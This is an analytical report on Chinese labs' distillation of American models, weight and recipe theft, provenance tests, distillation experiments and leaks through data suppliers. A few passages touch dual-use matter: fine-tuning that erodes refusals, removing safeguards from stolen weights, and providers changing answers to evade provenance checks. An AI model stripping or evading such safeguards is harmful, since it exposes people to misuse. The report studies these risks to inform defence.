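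HonestAGI also gave no false-alarm rate for a correlation of 0.927, which is a common weakness. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most existing methods use thresholds chosen from experience or pick the most similar candidate. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which evaluates another weight fingerprint on 29 pairs, lists chance matches in large collections of models as a problem that needs more study. Both Pangu and Qwen are public, so other researchers can run stricter tests on them.

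### What American owners can check

Only OpenAI and Anthropic can compare the weights of GPT and Claude with those of Kimi or Qwen, because the GPT and Claude weights are secret. They can do this privately, and a company that found a match could let a trusted third party repeat the comparison without publishing its own model. Their published accusations concern distillation and don't include a weight match. There is no equally clear test for distillation on a released model, so the companies have to rely on their account logs.

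An owner can prepare for theft by training a secret marker into its model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty essay, suggests training the model to give a particular response to a phrase, which the owner could try on a suspected copy. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests a more elaborate marker, a coded message spread over many of a model's answers. The researchers could still read almost every bit after further fine-tuning on three sets of instructions. Removing a large part of the weights damaged the message more, especially in a small Llama model.

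Markers of this kind also work through an API. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes another method that does, and it needs no preparation. The tester looks for multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then puts 40 of them to the suspect model. In one example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training chose the same option as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10.

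Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of the related ones at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Four earlier methods detected between 7 and 19 per cent. Even so, a positive result would not be proof. If one suspect in a hundred were really a copy, the chance that a model flagged by Stemma was one of them would be

$$\frac{0.878\times 0.01}{0.878\times 0.01+0.01\times 0.99}\approx 0.47$$

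A model trained heavily on another model's answers might also pick up some of its unusual mistakes, so a match would not necessarily mean stolen weights. But Stemma would still let OpenAI or Anthropic screen Chinese models whose weights they cannot download. Zhang and colleagues did not test it against a provider that deliberately changes its answers to the questions, as a company selling access to a stolen model might well do.

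## Experiments: what training on a stronger model's outputs achieves

Experiments can measure how much a student model gains from distillation, which even a conclusive test for distillation would not show. Experimenters choose the teacher, the student and the data, and can train the same student again with one thing changed. But most of their students are far smaller than the flagship Kimi and Qwen models, and most of their teachers are models that anyone can download, so the results are an imperfect guide to what a Chinese lab gains from training on millions of Claude's answers.

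### From prompts to a trained student

Guha, Marten and colleagues (*OpenThoughts*, 2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out what makes good training data for reasoning. They tested each step of building the dataset in turn. For each variant of a step, they made 31,600 examples and used them to fine-tune the same student model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept the variant that gave the best average score on eight tests of maths, coding and science.

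A lab first has to choose its prompts, and this choice strongly affects how well the student model performs. With R1 writing all the answers, students trained on the best source of coding questions averaged 38.8, and students trained on the worst averaged 21.6. Two good sources worked better than a mix of sixteen. Guha and colleagues then used small OpenAI models to select questions. GPT-4o mini rated how hard the coding questions were. GPT-4.1 mini answered the maths and science questions, and the researchers kept the questions with the longest answers.

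Next the lab collects answers. A model draws its tokens at random, so it can solve the same problem in many ways. Guha and colleagues settled on 16 answers per question, which worked about as well as using more questions. A lab that did the same with Claude would make 16 exchanges for every problem.

Labs often have a program check the stronger model's answers before training on them. But none of the filters that Guha and colleagues tried gave a significant improvement over training on all the answers. In an earlier version of their dataset, removing wrong answers helped a student model with 32 billion parameters and hurt one with 7 billion.

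The lab then fine-tunes the student on these answers. Guha and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning on a final set of 1.2 million examples. A company building a flagship model would go on to reinforcement learning.

Good examples from a teacher can save computing in this last stage. Under R1's method, a group of 16 attempts teaches the student nothing if they all fail, because they all get the same reward. If the student solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in the group is

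$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is 1.6 per cent for p = 0.001 and 56 per cent for p = 0.05. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions can raise a student's p from 0.001 to 0.05.

A lab can also improve a model without a stronger model's outputs. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, which itself distils other models, points out that a developer can have a model make many attempts, fine-tune it on the few that succeed, and repeat. This wastes some computing, but it works. He thinks that getting the first successes is rarely the main difficulty, and that labs struggle more to build varied tasks the model can't cheat on and to check the results reliably. A stronger model's worked solutions don't do either of those things for them.

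### When the teacher grades the student's own attempts

Whether a student learns from a teacher's text or from its full list of probabilities, it usually practises on answers that the teacher wrote. Once in use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used to merge V4's specialists, deals with this by having the student write the answers and the teacher grade them. Researchers applied it to language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, use the loss

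$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

x is the prompt, y is the student's answer of n tokens, v runs over the vocabulary, and p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for a token given the preceding text. This loss multiplies each logarithm by the student's probability, whereas Hinton's uses the teacher's. It is therefore high when the student assigns high probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

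In a simpler version, the teacher scores only the tokens that the student actually wrote:

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the earlier example, the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 0.03. A weaker student might give them 0.40 and 0.50. If the student writes "Sydney", the score is log(0.03/0.50), or about −2.8, and training makes that token less likely. If it writes "Canberra", the score is about +0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole attempt, but here an answer of 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 scores.

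A Chinese lab can't do this with Claude or GPT, because their APIs don't return a probability for every token of the student's text. The lab could ask Claude for a written grade instead, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, but it would get only one judgement for the whole attempt. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that this improves the student much. He calls such graders messy and thinks a lab couldn't afford to use a model like Claude Fable as one.

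### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Early experiments made distillation look much less powerful than it does now. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. People had already posted these conversations online, so the researchers didn't need to query OpenAI. About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts and judged around 70 per cent of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

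Tests with definite answers gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Extra training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on varied conversations made both models worse at factual questions while making them sound more like ChatGPT. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13 per cent of the time. The model trained on the most conversations did so 81 per cent of the time, nearly as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The raters had apparently rewarded confident, well-organised answers without noticing the errors.

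In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already has. They thought that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would take a dataset closer in size to a pre-training corpus. But fine-tuning the 13B model on 6,000 examples aimed at one kind of question closed almost two-thirds of its gap to ChatGPT on those questions. This second result has held up better than the claim in the title, because the most successful distillation since then has also targeted particular abilities.

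The experiment is also limited as evidence about Chinese labs. The LLaMA models were much weaker than the models those labs now start from, and the conversations contained none of the long reasoning that later models write. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that using ChatGPT to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which they did not do, might have improved the results.

### R1's lessons for a smaller model

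In January 2025 DeepSeek reported a direct comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning, using two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, coding and science problems. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with its R1 model.

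| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

For a model of this size, copying R1's reasoning worked better than learning to reason by trial and error, and took much less compute. This is probably the best public evidence that distillation can transfer real ability. It also explains why a lab with few chips would want to train on a stronger model's reasoning.

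But R1 got its reasoning ability largely from reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model, so the comparison can't show that a lab needs another developer's teacher model to build something like R1. The result for the 32B model also depended on how well DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning. Two months later Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that it had trained with reinforcement learning after an initial round of fine-tuning. It scored 78.3 on AIME 2024 when Guha and colleagues tested it, higher than DeepSeek's distilled model. Alibaba did not disclose what was in that first round, so QwQ does not show what reinforcement learning can do without a teacher.

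### OpenThoughts and the best teacher

Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the teacher for their final dataset. They trained the student, OpenThinker3-7B, without reinforcement learning, so the table shows what supervised fine-tuning alone can do.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 51.7 | 67.2 |
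| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Average of 12 tests | 24.0 | 55.3 | 64.2 |

On average the student closed 78 per cent of the gap to a teacher more than four times its size. The student learned more than style, since most of these tests check a final answer or run a program. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, but there the teacher did no better than the student before this training, so there was no gap to close. Nearly all the tests cover the subjects in the training data, so the result is little evidence of any effect on factual knowledge or ordinary conversation.

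After the training, the student also gave harmful answers to 55.5 per cent of the dangerous requests in one test, up from 14.5 per cent before. Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitating ChatGPT made models less toxic, but their data included ChatGPT's refusals, whereas maths and coding solutions contain few or none.

A weaker model can be the better teacher. Guha and colleagues found that models trained on QwQ's answers did better than those trained on R1's in all three subjects, although R1 itself had the higher average score. With maths data, the trained models averaged 44.2 when QwQ was the teacher and 41.6 when R1 was. The result is less surprising given that R1 led QwQ by only about one point on the average of 12 tests and was slightly behind in maths. In science, though, R1 was well ahead of QwQ and still the worse teacher.

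They also tried training on Claude 3.7's written reasoning. In one experiment, different models answered the same set of about 1,000 problems, mostly in maths. A student model trained on R1's answers scored 56.7 on AIME 2024, and one trained on Claude's scored 40.0. This is not surprising, because Claude 3.7 was itself weaker than R1 at competition maths. But replacing R1's science answers with Claude's also made the student slightly worse on most tests, even though the two models were about equally good at graduate-level science questions.

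Lambert writes more broadly that the leading open projects have had great difficulty using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model is often best. If he is right, a Chinese lab might lose less than expected by switching from Claude to an open-weight teacher. The evidence is thinner for long coding tasks, which made up most of MiniMax's alleged traffic. None of Guha and colleagues' tests required a model to work through a large software project.

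### Teachers that a lab makes itself

Ma and colleagues, from Peking University and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, tested a method in which a lab builds its own teachers. They fine-tuned one of Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter base models, then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it as specialists in maths, following instructions and software engineering. They tried several ways of combining the three specialists' skills in a single student. The table shows how much of the gap between the initial model and each specialist the student closed.

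| Method | Maths | Instructions | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 81% | 101% | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once | 89% | 91% | 84% |
| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The method in the first row is the closest to what an API customer can do. It worked perfectly well for following instructions but left a third of the gap open in software engineering, where a model may need dozens of steps to fix a program. On-policy distillation closed nearly all of that gap. It took only about 30,000 software attempts to reach the specialist's level, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more to come close.

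The method failed with an outside teacher. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and better model, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 before any of this training to 51.6. With the specialist as teacher, it had risen to 65.3. In a variant that used the outside teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the student got almost every problem wrong. The outside teacher's probabilities initially differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's did, so its feedback mostly penalised what the student wrote and gave the student little it could learn from.

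*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible way around this mismatch. A developer can calculate how post-training changed the teacher's predictions and apply only that change to the student. The developer needs the teacher's predictions from before and after post-training, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells the earlier version of its model.

On-policy distillation from in-house specialists has quickly become common. DeepSeek used it, as did Xiaomi for its 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company Upstage merged twelve specialists into one model. Lambert argues that as labs add stages like this and more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on another company's outputs accounts for less of the final performance. He seems right about the trend, but he doesn't measure the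 remaining effect.

In-house teachers don't remove outside models from the process either. Ma and colleagues' maths examples for the first fine-tuning came mainly from a public collection of R1's reasoning. They generated their instruction-following examples with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, so both models' outputs influenced the specialists.

### What 16 million exchanges amount to

If each reply had 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count would contain 32 billion tokens of replies. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the replies to all three accused labs together would equal about 0.2 per cent of that corpus. The total depends on the assumed reply length, so the table also gives results for a shorter reply and for 11,600 tokens, the average length of a piece of reasoning in the OpenThoughts data.

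| Tokens per exchange | 16 million exchanges | Share of V3's pre-training corpus | DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion tokens | 0.05% | 75 million tokens |
| 2,000 | 32 billion tokens | 0.2% | 300 million tokens |
| 11,600 | 186 billion tokens | 1.3% | 1.7 billion tokens |

This text would be too little to pre-train a model like V3, even with the longest replies. The larger counts from later in 2026 are also too small. At 2,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would make about 300 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3.

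Fine-tuning needs far less data. R1's main fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 exchanges would be almost a fifth of that, and 16 million would be 20 times as many. Lambert puts a typical set at around a million prompts. Much smaller sets can have a large effect. Guha and colleagues raised the student's average on eight tests from about 31 to 44 with 31,600 maths examples from QwQ. DeepSeek's supposedly trivial share could therefore have made a real difference in one or two subjects, if the prompts were good and it used most of the replies for training.

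But a coding task can take many exchanges. Ma and colleagues allowed their coding agents up to 50 turns per task. At 50 exchanges per task, 16 million exchanges would cover 320,000 tasks, and 150,000 would cover only 3,000. The exchange count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a fine-tuning set is large or modest, though a lab with tens of millions of exchanges could discard many of them and still have a large set.

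### What holds a student back

Training on a stronger model's outputs produces a good model only if the base model is already strong. Guha and colleagues trained two models of similar size on the same 100,000 examples. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.3 on AIME 2024, while Meta's Llama 3.1-8B reached 37.0. Llama had improved almost as much, but from a lower starting point. Gudibande and colleagues had also found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT conversations. A lab that can't pre-train or download a good model would get much less out of Claude's answers than Alibaba can.

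Long tasks are hard for imitators because their errors build up. Suppose a student makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. After its first mistake it is in a situation that the teacher's examples never covered, and it gets every later step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as εT is small. With 50 steps and a 1 per cent chance of error, the exact sum is about 11. A student that recovered at once from each mistake would get only half a step wrong on average. Real students fall somewhere in between, since a teacher's reasoning often includes corrections for them to imitate. But this would explain why fine-tuning on the specialists' text did worst in software engineering. It also explains why a lab that wants a good coding agent has to let it practise, whatever it has copied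 from Claude.

Hidden chains of thought are a more direct obstacle. Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work from 12,000 examples, which cut the average reasoning from about 11,600 tokens to 300. The student's average score fell by about half. A provider that shows customers only a short summary of a model's reasoning is therefore withholding much of what makes that reasoning good training data. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the original reasoning. But hiding the reasoning gives incomplete protection even if nobody extracts it, because a lab can ask the teacher to explain a finished answer, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude, or use the answer to check its own model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

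Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the teacher's abilities set a rough upper limit for a model trained to imitate it. Later work has found exceptions, usually where the student had some other source of correction. In one experiment by Guha and colleagues, R1 classified US Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither, and was right 73.9 per cent of the time. The researchers had R1 label 2,000 opinions five times each, kept only the answers that agreed with the majority, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The student was right 81.9 per cent of the time, without being given the correct labels. If R1's errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 88 per cent of the time, so voting could plausibly explain the whole improvement.

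Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also beat its specialist teachers on five of seven tests, by up to 1.8 points. But *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains that Xiaomi by default combined the teachers' scores with ordinary rewards for correct answers, so the extra points may not have come from imitation. Similarly, the developer of a Chinese model that started from Claude's answers and then overtook Claude would have needed a way to tell good answers from bad ones without relying on Claude being right, such as reinforcement learning.

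## Weights compared with training recipes and data

Distillation gives a Chinese lab a separate model with some of the abilities of Claude or GPT. Stealing Claude's weights would give the thief Claude itself, while stealing Anthropic's training recipe would let the thief try to build an equally good model. How much either theft is worth depends mostly on what the thief already has, especially how many chips.

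### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

The most thorough public comparison is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. Weights are ready to use, but the researchers consider some algorithmic insights more valuable in certain respects than any single model. They reason that a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can apply a stolen method to every model it trains later. A thief without those resources could still sell the method to a better-equipped lab.

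This argument is plausible, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they did not try to quantify the impact of stealing any particular insight. They use DeepSeek to illustrate how good methods can offset a shortage of hardware, and credit its success partly to "distillation from reasoning models". Their source is DeepSeek's own R1 paper, which describes distilling R1 into smaller models. The example supports the claim that methods can partly replace chips, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole the methods.

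The report also draws on 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025 and the other ten contributed separately. They rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. The final list has 44 attack methods in nine categories. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights, but six are new, including reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder and coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation.

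The twenty experts worried most about secrets leaking through people. They thought even an amateur could succeed with some methods, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting what former employees know. But the sample is small, and the experts rated how easily secrets could leak, so their ratings are weak evidence of how often Chinese labs have obtained any.

Romeo Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race to superhuman AI, gives an idea of the difference in size. He assumes that a thief would have to copy about 2 terabytes a month to get a frontier model's weights, but only about a kilobyte to get an important part of a month's research secrets. He calls this a millionfold difference, but by his own figures it is two billionfold. He also assumes that about 1,000 employees of a leading US lab have broad access to its secrets and that 0.5 per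 cent of them are compromised. If each employee's chance were independent, the probability that none was a spy would be

$$0.995^{1000}\approx 0.007$$

or less than 1 per cent. Dean chose the 0.5 per cent to be roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, a single case from wartime, so the result is only as good as that comparison.

RAND's five security levels for insights correspond to its five levels for weights, but they require different measures. A lab can rule out many attacks at once by keeping weights on servers and off laptops, but it can't restrict insights this way because researchers need them for their daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the knowledge up. At the second level, teams informally share sensitive research only with people who need it. At the third, the lab sets up formal compartments, and at the fourth it separates them cryptographically.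 At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the lab restricts travel and provides living quarters on site. The experts generally agreed that such measures would be very costly, but disagreed on whether the added security would be worth it.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage argues for concentrating on protecting weights. He suspects that guarding most secrets would cost too much, since a researcher can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are big files that hardly anyone needs to access directly, so a lab can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves its data centres. His argument is mainly about what a lab can defend, so it is compatible with RAND's view that a stolen insight may be worth more than stolen weights.

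### What weights allow that answers do not

A lab with Claude's weights would not face Anthropic's account limits, and would see the whole chain of thought and the probability of every possible next token. It could use Hinton's original form of distillation, or have Claude grade a student model's own attempts token by token. But if the two models split text into tokens differently, their probabilities don't line up. Ma and colleagues' experiment also showed that a larger outside model can be a poor token-by-token teacher.

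With the weights, a lab could also train the stolen model further, such as on Chinese legal documents or its own company's code. This is the biggest advantage over distillation, because the lab would start from everything the American developer had already put into the model. Brundage expects attackers will sometimes want the weights for this reason, when the quality of the base model matters a lot.

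Further training can also remove a model's safeguards, and it may not take much. Training on harmless maths and coding solutions was enough to make OpenThinker3-7B comply with dangerous requests far more often. An API customer can try to jailbreak a model, but the provider can watch for such attempts and block them. Someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals permanently.

### The chips needed to run a stolen model

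Suppose the stolen model has 1.6 trillion parameters, like DeepSeek's V4. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1.6 terabytes. To run it, the thief needs at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice more, because the chips also have to store the text they are processing. Almost any company or government could get that many.

Running the model for many users is much harder. In early 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 and R1 models had generated 168 billion tokens in a day on an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips, or roughly 93 million tokens per chip. American companies don't publish the size of their flagship models, but if the stolen model needed five times as much computing per token as DeepSeek's, each chip would generate about 19 million tokens a day.

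| Use of the stolen model | Tokens | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| As much text as the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count, at 2,000 tokens each | 32 billion | 1,800 chips for about a day |
| As much text as Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges | 302 billion | 1,800 chips for about nine days |
| A chatbot for 100 million people who each get 5,000 tokens a day | 500 billion a day | 27,000 chips permanently |

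A lab could use stolen weights to generate training data with a couple of thousand chips. In a day, it could produce as much text as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together allegedly collected in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Running the stolen model as a public chatbot would take many more chips, which the lab could otherwise use to train its own models, and would give OpenAI or Anthropic a chance to recognise the model.

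### Why steal a model that is already on sale?

Banerjee argues that most attackers would gain little from stealing a model that the public can already use. A state like Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, so it couldn't make money by selling access to the model. China is better placed, but a Chinese company with a stolen copy of GPT would still have to compete with OpenAI's next model. Banerjee thinks another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, though he doubts they'd be worth it when anyone can download a model only a couple of months behind.

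He also expects the thief to learn little about how to build better models. The weights show the model's architecture but not much about how the developer trained it. An exception would be a model trained on its developer's internal documents, which the thief might get it to repeat. Banerjee adds that hackers who get far enough into a lab to take its weights have probably taken many of its research secrets too. Any comparison of the two should therefore allow for the possibility that a spy gets both.

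Banerjee thinks attackers could remove a released model's safeguards and use it for harm, such as mass surveillance or weapons development. A government might consider those uses worth a large operation.

A commercial lab could have a different motive for stealing weights. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, in The Cipher Brief, warns that a "take and transfer" approach could let Chinese developers get around US chip controls and benefit from billions of dollars of American research. A lab that distilled a stolen model into its own would not need to run the stolen one for customers. If the stolen model were already on sale, though, the lab could get much of the same benefit by buying its answers through resellers, as Chinese labs allegedly do.

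That option doesn't exist for unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview because it could be used for cyberattacks, according to Trent Kannegieter in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. A Chinese intelligence agency that wanted such a model would have had a much stronger reason to steal the weights. Banerjee's main exception is for unreleased models, especially one that greatly speeds up AI research.

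### Expert data and practice environments

RAND's report does not cover raw datasets, but good data can also be very valuable. American labs pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems, worked solutions and criteria for grading a model's answers.

They also buy environments for reinforcement learning, which ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes as simulated worlds where a model can practise. To teach a model to make slides, a supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write a marking scheme. The model then makes many slide decks and gets rewards for the good ones. For coding, suppliers buy companies' old code, including its bugs and their engineers' fixes, and a lab can test whether its model finds the same fixes. Such environments supply the varied tasks and reliable checks that Beren Millidge thinks labs struggle to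 build.

Chinese labs can buy training data from American companies, so they don't have to steal it. According to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Forbes investigation found that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The sellers include Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, which also work for American labs. The total comes from unnamed industry sources, and the published figures for individual companies account for only a small part of it. ChinaTalk cites a report that AfterQuery gets half of its $100 million a year from Chinese customers. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) puts Mercor's Chinese share at roughly 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue. Even at the $2 billion annual rate Mercor had reached, that would be only $40 million a year. To reach the Forbes total, Surge,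 Turing and the others would have to sell Chinese labs about $410 million worth of data a year, which is possible but unconfirmed.

If the $500 million figure for expert data is roughly right, it is far more than the labs would have paid for distilled text. At 2,000 tokens per reply and $25 per million tokens, the replies in Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million, excluding prompts. This doesn't prove that expert data contributes more to Chinese models, since Claude's answers may be worth far more than they cost. But the labs probably wouldn't spend so much on human experts if they could get everything they needed from Claude.

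ChinaTalk argues that these environments may matter more than distillation because reinforcement learning is the last stage of training and determines a model's final ability. But a stage is not more important just because it comes last, and the evidence ChinaTalk cites from recent models is mixed. Mistral Large 4 owed most of its gains to reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from supervised fine-tuning.

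### How data and know-how leak through suppliers

A supplier that has made a training product for an American lab can often resell it at almost no cost. Chinese labs have reportedly bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. This saves them from wasting chips on poor reinforcement learning environments. ChinaTalk cites a study in which generating the model's attempts at tasks took more than 70 per cent of reinforcement learning time. If a quarter of those attempts would have gone into useless environments, a lab that knew which ones to avoid would save about 18 per cent of its reinforcement learning time, but it would still have to generate the remaining attempts itself.

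American labs can pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights, and the contract can stop a supplier from selling the same copy of PowerPoint to anyone else. But the supplier's staff still learn which tasks were too easy and which marking schemes rewarded the wrong thing, and they will not repeat those mistakes when they build for the next customer.

Staff can also take documents with them when they change jobs. In September 2025 the data company Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive who had joined Mercor the month before. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale accused Ling of downloading more than 100 confidential documents and sharing them with Mercor. The documents allegedly included strategies for a large customer, so the allegation is partly about sales. Both companies are American, but a move to a Chinese lab could spread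 know-how in the same way.

In March 2026 hackers got into Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI, by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that seemed to show internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports said the stolen files might also include customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

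The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. These customers were well placed to know what Mercor had held for them, so their reaction is some evidence that the files could have included valuable material.

The thieves allegedly offered the data for $1 million without exclusive rights. Kannegieter notes that Mercor paid its contractors more than $1.5 million every day, and suggests that the data could have cost many times the asking price to produce. Nobody has established publicly how much training data the files contained. A large share of the finished datasets would be a bargain at $1 million, but 4 terabytes of videos and personal records would be of little use to a model developer.

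Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to try to get the data, but gives no evidence that any did. Any that tried would have taken a risk for something they could often buy. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to find more customers, including Chinese model developers.

A synthetic data pipeline would be easier to steal than the datasets. Its prompts, filters and marking instructions are mostly short texts, and the most valuable part may be knowing which choices work. In the OpenThoughts experiments, for example, the source of the coding questions made a big difference, and a researcher could name the best source in one sentence. Guha and colleagues published their results, but a commercial lab would keep such findings secret.

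Training data loses value as models improve. ChinaTalk notes that a developer who waits long enough can have a strong model make training examples such as slides, or even build the environment in which other models practice. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell each product to as many customers as possible while it still has value.

### A worked comparison

Suppose training methods improve by a factor of g each year. A stolen recipe that is t years ahead of the thief's own methods then multiplies the thief's effective compute by

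$$M = g^{t}$$

By RAND's figure of a threefold gain per year, a training recipe that is one year ahead triples effective compute, and one that is six months ahead multiplies it by about 1.7.

Stolen weights save the thief a whole training run. Suppose an American lab trains a model for three months on 100,000 chips, or 300,000 chip-months. A lab whose methods are a year behind would need 900,000 chip-months to train an equally good model. That would take nine months with as many chips as the American lab, or 45 months with a fifth as many.

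| What the thief has | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Its own methods, a year behind | 9 months | 45 months |
| The stolen recipe | 3 months | 15 months |
| The stolen weights | None | None |

Now suppose that freely available models catch up with the American one after six months. The thief with 100,000 chips can use the stolen recipe to finish its own model in three months, which leaves it three months of advantage. If copying the weights took two months, stealing them would give it four months of advantage, only one more than the recipe. After the six months, the weights no longer give the thief an advantage, but it can use the recipe again in its next model.

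With only 20,000 chips, the thief would finish its model nine months after an equally good one became available for anyone to download. It could use the recipe to improve a smaller model, or for the parts of post-training that need less compute, but it would have to steal the weights to get a model of this quality early. So a thief with many chips should usually prefer the recipe, while one with few should prefer the weights unless it needs to serve many customers.

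The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from the eight-month halving time estimated by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an annual gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found a gain of about threefold in a 2025 study of falling prices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the annual gain had risen to about fourfold.

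| Gain per year | Recipe one year ahead | Six months ahead | Four months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of Ho's interval) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 (RAND, Gundlach) | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5.3 (fast end of Ho's interval) | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

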